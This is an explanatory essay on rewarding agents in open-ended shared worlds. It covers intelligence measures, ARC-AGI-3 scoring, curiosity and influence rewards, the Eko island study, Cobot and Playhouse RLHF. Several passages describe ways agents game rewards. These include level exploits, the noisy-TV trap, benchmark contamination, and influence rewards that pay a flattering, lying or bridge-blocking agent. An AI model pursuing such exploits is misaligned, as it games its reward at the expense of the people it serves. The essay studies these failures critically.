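There is also no way to calculate K exactly. To find the shortest program that produces some description, one could try every program, starting with the shortest. Some of these programs would run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. The search may find a 500-bit program that works while shorter ones are still running, and it is not always possible to tell whether one of those will eventually produce the same description.

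A practical test therefore has to approximate the formula. Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this is not straightforward. One approach is to generate random programs, with short ones more likely, treat each as an environment, let the agent act in it for a limited time, and average the rewards.

### Tests that contain other agents

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out to build a practical intelligence test. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score. The tasks get harder when the subject succeeds and easier when it fails. *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the summary of their anYnt project, describes the aim as a quick estimate that improves the longer the test runs. They hoped the test would eventually work for apes, people and machines.

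A short random program is very unlikely to contain another agent, so a test based on such programs hardly measures social ability. In 2011 Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues proposed a different way of weighting environments, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after the two naturalists who discovered natural selection. Under this distribution, environments contain other agents that have survived selection for ability, much as a deer's surroundings include wolves descended from successful hunters.

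The Darwin-Wallace distribution is also impossible to compute, so its inventors suggested building a test in stages, where agents that pass one level become the other participants at the next. This is much like an autocurriculum, but its purpose is to measure agents, and their scores are hard to compare because they depend on who else is in the test. A score of 0.6 among weak agents may indicate less ability than 0.4 among strong ones.

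In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested some of these ideas by giving people and a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, Q-learning, the same tasks, based on the anytime test. The two got similar scores, although people can do far more than Q-learning can. The tasks may have missed this difference because they left out social intelligence. In 2012, the researchers put several learning algorithms together in competitive and cooperative versions of the tasks, and concluded that many problems remained before anyone could measure social intelligence this way.

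### Measuring how fast an agent learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently an agent acquires new skills. An agent that has played millions of games of chess may beat a child who learned the rules yesterday, but that doesn't make it the faster learner. Legg and Hutter's formula also favours fast learners, since an agent usually earns less reward while it is still learning. But the formula doesn't adjust for what the agent already knew.

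Chollet's first test consisted of puzzles with coloured grids. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo.

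The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and it kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. This is what it means when it says that humans can solve all the games. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by how many actions they took and uses the upper-median person as the baseline. If that person took h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for the level is

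S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

as *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula from the official scoring program. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

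The cap of 1.15 exists partly because agents may find exploits. If a level normally takes 20 actions and an agent finds a trick that takes only 2, the uncapped formula would give it a score of 100 for that level, which would outweigh everything else. With the cap, the trick still earns slightly more than full marks.

In March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December 4, when the foundation released the results reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%.

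These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets a model save notes for later use. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

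Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness and maximum effort. The benchmark therefore measures a model together with its memory, so a designer comparing two agents has to give them the same kind of memory.

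The results are good evidence that these models can learn unfamiliar games quickly, because the scores come from private games that the foundation deliberately made different from the public ones. They are much weaker evidence of how the models would behave in a shared world, because nothing in an ARC-AGI-3 game changes until the player acts, and nobody else is in the game who might lose out.

### Whether the measure can serve as a reward

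Universal intelligence is a weighted average of an agent's rewards over many environments. To train an agent on it, a designer would sample environments in proportion to their weights and give the agent the ordinary reward in each. XLand does roughly this, using games that its designers specified and percentiles instead of an average. The second view is therefore less opposed to the first than it appears, because the designer still has to supply the rewards within each environment. The definition adds only a rule for how much each environment counts.

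Chollet's measure is harder to use as a reward because it concerns an agent's first encounter with a task. Once an agent has trained on a game, a better score may only mean that it remembers the game, so training needs a constant supply of new ones. Games with human baselines are expensive. The foundation tested 486 people and paid each at least $115 per session. Even if everyone came only once, the fees came to about $56,000, or over $400 for each of the 135 games in the final collection. At that price, a million new games would cost more than $400 million, excluding design costs.

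A program could generate games much more cheaply, and the designer could compare each agent with earlier agents instead of with people. But then the score would no longer measure how an agent compares with people, and the agent might learn only the patterns in that program's games.

Another problem is that the agent gets no reward until it finishes a level, because the score depends on how many actions it took. The foundation accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. An agent that starts by acting at random would therefore almost never get a reward to learn from, much like the capture-the-flag agents that learned nothing from winning alone. The winner of a preview competition in 2025 avoided this by training a network to predict which actions would change the picture on the screen. It scored 12.58%, but changing the picture is a rather poor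 proxy for finishing a level.

The scoring may also discourage curiosity. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the squared term as a penalty on exploration. The human baseline includes the actions people took to work out the rules, so an agent can explore about as much as they did without losing marks. But an agent usually needs to explore far more than that during training.

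Large language models begin with enough knowledge to solve some levels, so they get rewards to learn from. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that used reinforcement learning for some of its submissions, without training on the test games. The entry's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 75.56. Frieder attributes the results to many design choices working together, so the results don't show how much reinforcement learning helped.

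Training a model on a test can also stop the test measuring what it used to. The foundation believes this happened to the first two versions of ARC. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, millions of times over. The model then needs much less ability to adapt, because almost any new puzzle resembles one it has practised. The foundation cites Gemini 3 as evidence, because it correctly matched ARC's numbers to colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

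Something similar happened with a harness for ARC-AGI-3 that researchers built after studying three of the public games. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

Legg and Hutter argued against defining intelligence by any practical test, comparing intelligence to randomness. If "random" meant passing a particular set of statistical tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Reinforcement learning does something similar automatically, because it searches for whatever policy scores well. Their argument for keeping the definition separate from the test is therefore also a reason not to train on the test.

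The foundation responds by keeping most of its games private and replacing the benchmark when models master it. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can invent new ideas. This approach works reasonably well for a test, but agents can't train on games that stay hidden from them. A designer would do better to train agents on something else and use the measure only occasionally, to choose between finished agents.

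Even then, the measure would settle only part of the choice on the island. It could show which of the three agents learns unfamiliar games fastest, but the fastest learner might well be the flatterer.

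## The view that agents should be rewarded for novelty and learning

An agent that starts ARC-AGI-3 by acting at random has almost no reward to learn from. An open-ended world makes this worse because it may have no levels to finish. One solution is to reward agents for learning itself. An agent that keeps finding things it can't yet predict, and then learns to predict them, should become steadily more capable, and the designer doesn't have to list those things in advance.

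Reward computed from the agent's own experience, and not from success at a task, is called intrinsic reward. Reward from the environment, such as points for wood, is extrinsic. Designers often add the two:

r = rᵉ + βrⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. In a world with no task at all, only the intrinsic part is left.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

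The simplest intrinsic reward, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, rewards an agent for encountering what it failed to predict. A network in the agent predicts the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. After each step, the training software gives the agent a reward equal to the prediction error, then trains the network on the new observation. Familiar places become predictable and stop yielding reward, so the agent goes somewhere else.

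Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails if something in the world is random. An agent watching a television that shows static can never predict the next picture, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that no amount of data can reduce. An agent can't tell from the size of an error which kind caused it.

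One attempted fix was to have the agent predict only the features of the world it can affect, so that it would ignore a television in the corner. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker et al., 2021) describes how other researchers defeated this fix by giving the agent a remote control. The agent's actions then changed the picture, so the static counted as something it could affect.

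### Rewarding learning progress

An older repair, which Schmidhuber also suggested in 1991, is to reward the fall in the error instead of the error. Suppose an agent can either watch static or push a raft around in the river. The numbers here are invented:

| Visit | Raft: error | Raft: fall in error | Static: error | Static: fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 6 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
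| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

If the reward is the error, the agent earns 16 from five visits to the raft and 30 from five visits to the television. If the reward is the fall in error, it earns 7 from the raft and nothing from the television. By the fifth visit, the agent earns nothing from the raft either, so it has a reason to look for something new.

Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards the drop in the logarithm of the error, so halving the error earns about 0.69 whether it falls from 8 to 4 or from 2 to 1. A second network estimates what the error would have been before the latest round of training, because a direct comparison with one earlier model can be negative even when the agent has learned something.

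They tested Learning Progress Monitoring on MountainCar, a simple simulation of a car in a valley, by dividing the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counting how many each agent visited. Without noise, their agent visited 76.5% of the bins, and four of the six rival methods did better. They then added an action that froze the car and showed the agent random observations, much like the remote control. Coverage fell from 90.9% to 12.8% for the method that predicts only what the agent can affect, but only to 67.0% for Learning Progress Monitoring, the highest score with noise. Rewarding learning progress therefore seems to work well in noisy worlds, though it may lead to slightly less exploration than some other methods when there is no noise.

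A shared world is noisy, but an agent can learn to predict some of what people do. Because people's habits also change, an agent rewarded for learning progress would probably have a lasting reason to spend time near them and try things out on them. None of these tests included people, so they don't show how well the method would separate a person's habits from behaviour that can't be predicted.

### Who has to be surprised

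The definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues, which asks for output that is both novel and learnable, applies the same idea to a whole system. An observer who has seen the system's output up to time t tries to predict what it will produce at a later time T. Call the size of the observer's error ℓ(t, T). In symbols, the two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and T, there is some later time T′ for which E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
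- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The observer also decides what counts as an error. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who follows another laboratory's papers and tries to predict their methods and results but not their font. Under this definition, the interesting parts of an output are the parts the observer chooses to learn about.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on what the observer already knows and can learn. A system that keeps designing new aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse can't learn from the designs, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them.

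When people and agents share a world, the designer has to choose who the observer is. If each agent is its own observer, the reward is much like the intrinsic rewards above. But an agent with a larger memory than ours could keep finding its own work novel and learnable long after people had stopped understanding it, which is one reason Hughes and colleagues put human observers first. People also differ from each other. As AlphaZero trains, an average Go player stops being able to learn from its games sooner than an expert does. On the island, a six-year-old and a civil engineer would disagree about how surprising the bridge was.

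The definition also requires an observer who is outside the system and cannot intervene, and nobody on the island meets that requirement. If the surprise of the people there determines the reward, they become what Hughes and colleagues call proxy observers, whose feedback steers the system. An agent could then make its work count as more novel just by hiding it until it was finished. A designer could instead ask a few people who never enter the world to watch recordings of it. That would be a fair test, but far too slow as a source of reward.

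### Choosing tasks that people find interesting

An agent can also make progress on things that nobody cares about. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) imagine one that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new patterns. They expect agents to exploit any formula for interestingness, so they use a language model to judge what is interesting. The model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people mention what interests and bores them.

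OMNI works in four steps:

1. It tracks the agent's success rate on each task with a fast-moving and a slow-moving average. A large gap between the two means that the agent is currently improving at the task, or forgetting it. Tasks with large gaps get more weight.
2. A language model receives a list of the tasks that the agent already does well, and judges which of the others people would find interesting.
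3. OMNI multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001.
4. The agent trains on tasks drawn according to these weights, and earns reward for completing them.

If a boring task starts with a weight of 0.5 and an interesting one with 0.1, the boring task ends up with 0.0005, so the interesting one comes up 200 times as often.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, after removing the need to survive. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

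| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the language model | 82 | 14 |

Most of the improvement came from learning progress, but the language model also helped a good deal, even on the full set of tasks. However, the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, and the language model mostly had to detect near-repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of six. This is much easier than judging whether a new kind of tower is worth building.

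*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a follow-up to OMNI, has a language model write new tasks as computer code and then compares each one with the most similar tasks in an archive. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 also uses an AI model to set tasks. In OMNI, the model's judgement of which tasks are interesting affects only which tasks the agent practises, so an agent that completes a task inconsiderately gets the same reward as one that completes it considerately.

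### Influence on other participants

The intrinsic rewards so far treat other participants as one more thing to learn about. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what the others do. Agent k's influence reward is

cᵏ = Σⱼ D[ p(aʲ | aᵏ, s) ‖ p(aʲ | s) ]

The first probability describes what agent j is likely to do in situation s given what k actually did. The second is the average over everything k might have done instead. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two are, and Σ sums this over all the other agents.

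Suppose A is equally likely to walk to the bridge or stay put. B goes to the bridge with probability 0.9 if A walks there and 0.1 if A stays, so B goes half the time overall. When A walks, its reward is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If B ignores A, the reward is 0.

Jaques and colleagues added this influence reward to the ordinary reward in two games about collecting apples, in which each agent gains in the short run by leaving the effort or the restraint to others. Groups with the influence reward eventually collected considerably more in total. In one run, the agent with the reward learned to move only when going after an apple. Another agent, which couldn't see the apple, learned that this movement meant food was nearby, so the first agent gained influence by giving it useful information.

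But *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the formula rewards an agent for its influence whether or not that influence benefits anyone. On the island, the flatterer has plenty of influence, and so would an agent that blocked the bridge. The paper instead has agents maximise empowerment, meaning control over their own future states.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative. In a second experiment, they rewarded agents only for influence through messages. The listeners earned nothing for being influenced, so they had no reason to act on a message unless it helped them get apples. Agents that were more open to influence tended to collect more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the correlations compare runs with different settings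 and random starting points. In a run where training went well, agents may have become better at both listening and collecting.

The defence also depends on the listener learning to ignore bad advice. Jaques and colleagues note that an agent that lies loses its influence if it meets the listener repeatedly, but may not if they meet only once. People can take a long time to notice that someone is manipulating them, and some never do.

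### Agents that revise their own rewards

Bailey objects more generally that an agent rewarded for novelty may give up a behaviour that keeps it alive for one that is merely newer. The designer has also still decided for the agents that exploring matters most. Bailey's alternative, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), lets a population change its own rewards.

The simulated creatures, called Ents, eat, mate and can live for about 200 seconds. An Ent's reward is a weighted sum of seven things, including the food it eats, its offspring, pain, and the coins it picks up. When a mother gives birth, the simulation compares the reward she has collected from each source with the total she inherited as the expectation for her age. If she has collected more than expected, her offspring inherits a slightly higher weight and expectation for that source. If she has collected less,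 both go down. The weight for pain is the only one that never changes.

A mother cannot tell which of her habits are good. The method works because Ents with harmful habits have fewer offspring, so fewer Ents inherit their adjustments.

Bailey tested this with coins, which were useless but started with a weight of 0.3. When the Ents' behaviour was fixed, 30 coins every ten seconds did no harm, but 50 or more always wiped out the population, because the Ents collected coins instead of eating and mating. Bailey then increased the supply gradually. Ents that could learn, but whose rewards stayed fixed, lasted about 50% longer than Ents that couldn't learn, but also died out. With RULE, the weight for coins fell towards zero and the population survived more than 250 coins every ten seconds. The Ents still picked up nearby coins, but they no longer left food or mates to get them.

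The coins' weight rose to the maximum of 1 when Bailey made them give energy and increase the chance of reproduction, and fell almost to zero when they did harm. Ents that had never seen a coin and began with a weight close to zero ignored the useless coins but learned to collect the beneficial ones.

These are good results for a fixed list of rewards, but someone had to include coins in that list, and Bailey leaves open how agents could add a reward for something nobody had thought of. The method was also fragile. When the Ents' bodies could evolve as well, the population collapsed if the supply of coins rose quickly. If the supply rose more slowly, the Ents evolved into a huge population of small, short-lived creatures that collected nearly all the coins and survived anyway. The Ents could also send signals and give each other things, but these behaviours showed no consistent trend, so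 the experiments are weak evidence about social behaviour.

The bigger problem for a shared world is that RULE favours whatever helps the agents multiply, which may not suit the people. Li and colleagues also let the reward change during training, but they have a separate AI designer examine the model's outputs and scores and make the changes.

### Claude alone on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave their agents no reward. They put 13 copies of Claude Opus 4.7 on 13 identical simulated islands for 30 hours, each with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They named the agent Eko. Every hour the software reset the island and cleared the model's context, but kept the notes the agent had written. The model did not change, so anything the agent learned had to be in those notes. Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message prompted it to continue.

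The agents built towers, drew pictures with cubes, invented a kind of bowling and ran experiments on the island's physics. One challenged itself to hop around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground. Another reviewed its record of 50 juggling catches, worked out that the cube had never really left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in 25 sessions in a row and never got onto a raised platform.

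Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four tasks they hadn't been told about, and compared them with 13 fresh copies:

- On building as many five-block towers as possible, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of the fresh ones. The island starts with only enough cubes for two, so the rest had to come from smashing the rock against the ground.
- On getting objects to the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 and the fresh ones 3.5.
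- On throwing a block up to that point without climbing, three experienced agents failed, compared with more than half of the fresh ones.
- On building the tallest tower, the groups did about equally well.

When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two and its other scores didn't change. This is strong evidence that the skill was stored in the notes. The notes also contained mistakes. Another agent had written that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead, and its towers got taller after the researchers deleted this.

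The study shows that undirected exploration can teach a model something useful. It doesn't show that 30 hours of play teaches more than 30 hours of practice would, because the fresh agents had spent no time on the island. It also doesn't test intrinsic reward, though if anything it suggests that a capable model may not need intrinsic reward.

It is also debatable how undirected the exploration was. One of the files described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. The researchers ran five more agents without that file, but the model still had what it had learned from people. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the study, co-author Phillip Isola said that the system did not "suddenly magically decide to play" and had learned from human culture. The psychologist Gordon Burghardt, whose criteria for play the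 study used, agreed that the behaviour met some of them. Other researchers wanted more evidence about cognition and motivation.

Each agent was alone, and the hourly reset reversed everything the agent had done. One agent threw its ring into the sea and built a stone heart in memory of it, and the next reset brought the ring back. On a shared island, somebody else might have needed that ring. Cloos and colleagues themselves recommend that agents play only in places built for safe exploration.

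### Novelty and usefulness

Rewarding learning progress stops agents from seeking out random static, because they can't learn to predict it, but it doesn't stop them from building towers that nobody needs. Once an agent has learned to build one tower, it no longer earns reward for that tower, but it can earn more by learning to build a slightly different one.

Defenders of novelty reply that things with no immediate use often turn out to be useful later. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman have argued that the steps towards a difficult goal often don't resemble the goal, so an agent that pursues it directly will miss them. Hughes and colleagues cite POET, a system that trained agents to cross simulated terrain, continually altered the terrain, and sometimes moved an agent from one landscape to another. Its agents eventually crossed terrain that agents trained directly on it could not.

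Eko provides a smaller example. Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known. The trick had no obvious use until the throwing task. One agent completed that task in 60 seconds with the trick in its notes, and took 19 minutes after the researchers deleted that note.

This argument supports giving agents some time to explore, but it is a poor reason to reward only novelty and learning. Hughes and colleagues accept that an open-ended system may end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins, and that nobody yet knows how to steer one effectively while keeping it open-ended. A designer can keep β small, so that curiosity helps the agent discover behaviours and the extrinsic reward determines which ones it keeps. The designer then still faces the problem of choosing an extrinsic reward.

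Curiosity also gives an agent no reason to be considerate. An agent could learn a lot about people by removing a bridge they rely on and watching what they do, and it would earn reward for as long as it kept learning from their reactions.

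## The view that the people in the world should give the reward

The main argument for letting people give the reward is that they can often tell whether an agent has behaved sensibly in a particular case, even though nobody can write a rule that covers every case. If an agent removed a bridge to see how people reacted, for example, they would object without needing a definition of considerate behaviour.

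Even a simple request can be hard to turn into a rule. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example of asking someone to put a ball close to a box. The closest place is technically inside the box, but the speaker probably wants the ball next to it. A program that rewarded the agent for reducing the distance would give the highest reward for putting the ball inside, but anybody watching would see that this was a mistake.

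*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) applied this idea to Minecraft. The organisers chose four tasks whose reward functions they expected to be hard to write. They gave competitors a short English description of each task and a set of human demonstrations, but no reward function. People who had read the same descriptions then judged the agents. The following year's contest, described in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), also ranked its entries by human judgement.

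The judges in these contests assessed only finished agents. Rewarding an agent throughout its training takes far more judgements, which people tried to supply in two experiments.

### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. It resembles a mansion, and its users create the rooms and objects. They talk, move around and hug each other by typing commands. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, an agent that spent most of its time in the mansion's Living Room, usually with five to twenty people.

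Cobot was already popular because it could tell people who interacted with whom. In May 2000, the researchers also let it act without being asked. Every few minutes, it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two people who had not yet interacted in front of it. Four other actions started a topic, either by saying that Cobot wanted to discuss sports or politics or by quoting a sentence from the sports or political pages of the *Boston Globe*. The last two took a noun or a verb phrase from the recent conversation and used it to start a "roll call", a local game in which people announce that they agree with a phrase.

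Anybody could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. The software also counted some gestures that people already used, such as hugging and spanking, as weaker rewards and punishments. It credited each reward or punishment to whichever of the nine actions Cobot had taken most recently. This was sometimes a mistake, because people were reacting to Cobot's answer to a question instead.

Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions. About one in twenty drew a response, for a total of 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people.

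The researchers gave each person a separate value function, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to in a given situation. Cobot then chose from a mixture of the policies it had learned for the people present. Isbell and colleagues had three reasons for this:

- People have different tastes, so Cobot's best action depends heavily on who is in the room.
- Cobot had to learn quickly, or people would think their feedback made no difference and stop giving it. A single value function would have had to learn what the presence of each of about 250 people meant, from fewer than 700 events a month.
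- A few people were likely to give most of the feedback, and the researchers didn't want them to control how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

They were right about the last point, since 218 of the 254 people gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, called User M, gave it 594 times. Separate value functions limited User M's influence, but a designer still has to decide how to combine the preferences of everyone in the room.

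User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's learned policy for them chose roll calls 99% of the time. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, which Cobot's policy for them chose 38% of the time, compared with 11% if it had chosen at random among the nine actions. When either person came in, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what they liked. Cobot also learned that User O particularly disliked roll calls when there had already been several. But for most people the policy stayed close to random, because they had given too little feedback.

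### Why Cobot's average reward fell

Cobot's average reward fell, although a rising average is the usual sign of successful reinforcement learning. Isbell and colleagues argue that average reward is a poor measure of success in such a world, and that the fall didn't mean people were becoming less satisfied.

One problem is that people's tastes drift. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and something they enjoyed at first could become irritating. The other problem is that satisfied people stop giving feedback. Users M and S both gave less feedback as the experiment went on, while Cobot was learning to do what they had rewarded.

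This explanation is plausible, but a person who has lost interest also stops giving feedback, and the reward record looks the same in both cases. The researchers therefore compared the actions each person had rewarded with the actions Cobot learned to take. For Users M and S, these matched very closely. This is good evidence that Cobot learned from their feedback, but not that they enjoyed its company more.

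People rarely praise chatbots. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 messages that people sent after a chatbot's reply. About 82% contained no explicit feedback and 17% contained negative feedback, leaving about 1% that could be positive. If people in a shared world mostly respond to mistakes, an agent that treats silence as zero reward might learn to do as little as possible.

Cobot also changed the people training it. A later account, *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), reports that users began competing for a higher place on Cobot's list of favourite playmates. Others complained that it filled the room with unwanted messages. The researchers added a command to silence it for a while, and let some regulars tell it to ignore particular people. A designer who relies on people for reward therefore can't treat their preferences as fixed, partly because the agent may change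 them.

### The Playhouse

Cobot's feedback was enough to choose between nine ready-made actions, but it would have been far too little to teach an agent to walk, handle objects and hold a conversation. One solution is to train a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this approach back to TAMER, a method in which a model learned from people's scores of an agent's actions. In 2017, researchers similarly trained a model on people's choices between clips of Atari games.

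DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a reward model in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of furniture, toys and household objects. One participant, the setter, gives instructions and asks questions. The other, the solver, carries out the instructions and answers the questions. Training had five steps:

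1. People played both roles, and the agent learned to imitate the human solvers. Without this step, it would have moved at random and talked nonsense, and people would have had almost nothing to judge.
2. People played the setter while the agent played the solver.
3. Raters watched recordings and marked moments when the solver made progress or went backwards.
4. A reward model learned from these marks.
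5. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to earn reward from the model, while it also continued to imitate people.

If the setter asked the solver to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, raters were instructed to give a positive mark when the solver picked up the duck, entered the bedroom or put the duck on the shelf. They were to give a negative mark if it picked up something else, wandered into another room or knocked things over.

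The raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes total about three and a half years of recordings.

The people in the house set the tasks, but people who watched afterwards gave the marks. Once the reward model has learned from these marks, it can score new behaviour without anyone watching, which makes the method fast enough for training.

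### From marks to reward

Many reward models learn from comparisons between two attempts at the same task. This works well for two summaries of the same article, but two episodes in the Playhouse may have different rooms, instructions and conversations. The Interactive Agents Team instead compared two moments in the same episode. If a rater gave a positive mark between the two moments, the team took this to mean that the rater preferred the later one.

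The reward model gives each moment a utility, U, based on everything that has happened in the episode so far. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of relating scores to choices, the probability that a rater prefers moment 2 to moment 1 is

P = σ(U₂ − U₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the two utilities are equal, the probability is 0.5. If U₂ is higher by 2, it is about 0.88.

The team called its version the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model because it compares moments across time. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, L, which depends on the marks between the two moments:

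- If all the marks are positive, L = −ln σ(U₂ − U₁).
- If all the marks are negative, L = −ln σ(U₁ − U₂).
- If there are no marks, L = C(U₂ − U₁)², where C is a constant. This keeps the utility steady when nothing important happens.
- If there are marks of both kinds, training ignores the pair.

For example, suppose there is one positive mark between the two moments. If the network puts U₂ above U₁ by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it puts U₂ below U₁ by 2, the loss is about 2.13, so training pushes U₂ up and U₁ down.

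The team also created artificial mistakes in about a third of the episodes by replacing either the setter's instruction or one of the solver's utterances with an instruction or utterance from another episode. This taught the model that behaviour which is right for one instruction is usually wrong for another.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in predicted utility:

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

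where xₜ is what the solver has seen and heard up to step t. Here is an invented trace for the orange duck, with several steps left out between the events:

| Event | Predicted utility | Reward since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Setter gives the instruction | 0.0 | – |
| Agent picks up the duck | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Agent carries it into the bedroom | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Agent drops it | 0.7 | −0.8 |
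| Agent picks it up again | 1.5 | +0.8 |
| Agent puts it on the shelf | 3.0 | +1.5 |

Before discounting, the rewards add up to 3.0, the difference between the last utility and the first. Dropping the duck and picking it up again adds nothing to the total, as long as the utility returns to its earlier level. If the agent earned a fixed reward each time it picked up the duck, it could earn more by repeatedly dropping the duck and picking it up again.

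### Practising with recorded people

Since people couldn't take part in every training attempt, the team mainly used setter-replay. The software chose a recorded episode, put the house back in its original state and replayed everything the human setter had said and done. The agent could behave differently from the original solver.

The recorded setter can't respond to these differences. Suppose the setter asks for a ball in a box, and the agent asks whether to use the white one or the red one. The raters' instructions gave this as an example of a question that deserves a positive mark. But in setter-replay nobody answers it, so the agent can't learn what to do with the reply. It also can't learn to repair a misunderstanding, or find out that a person has become impatient. Setter-replay is also limited to the recorded instructions, while people in an open-ended world keep inventing new ones.

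The team also trained a second agent to imitate human setters, so that the setter could react. Solvers trained with this agent did about as well with live people as those trained by setter-replay. They did equally well on an easier set of test instructions but worse on a difficult set. Besides reacting, a setter needs to ask for the range of things that people ask for.

### How well the agents did with people

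In the main test, people gave the trained agent instructions and questions for five minutes and judged whether it succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time, 93% as often as human solvers in similar conditions, which implies that the humans succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent also did significantly better than one trained only by imitation, and worked faster.

This is fairly strong evidence because live people made the final judgements, not the reward model that trained the agent. But it is evidence about following instructions, from episodes with one person and one agent, in which the agent had no project of its own that could conflict with anyone else's.

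The team also tested whether it could repeat the process, using the task of building towers. People asked the imitation agent for towers of various kinds in 55,000 episodes, and raters marked the results. The team trained a reward model and a new agent, collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent, and trained both again. DeepMind gives the success rates:

| Solver | Success at building towers |
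|---|---|
| Imitation only | 28% |
| After one round of feedback | 57% |
| After two rounds | 72% |
| People | 61% |

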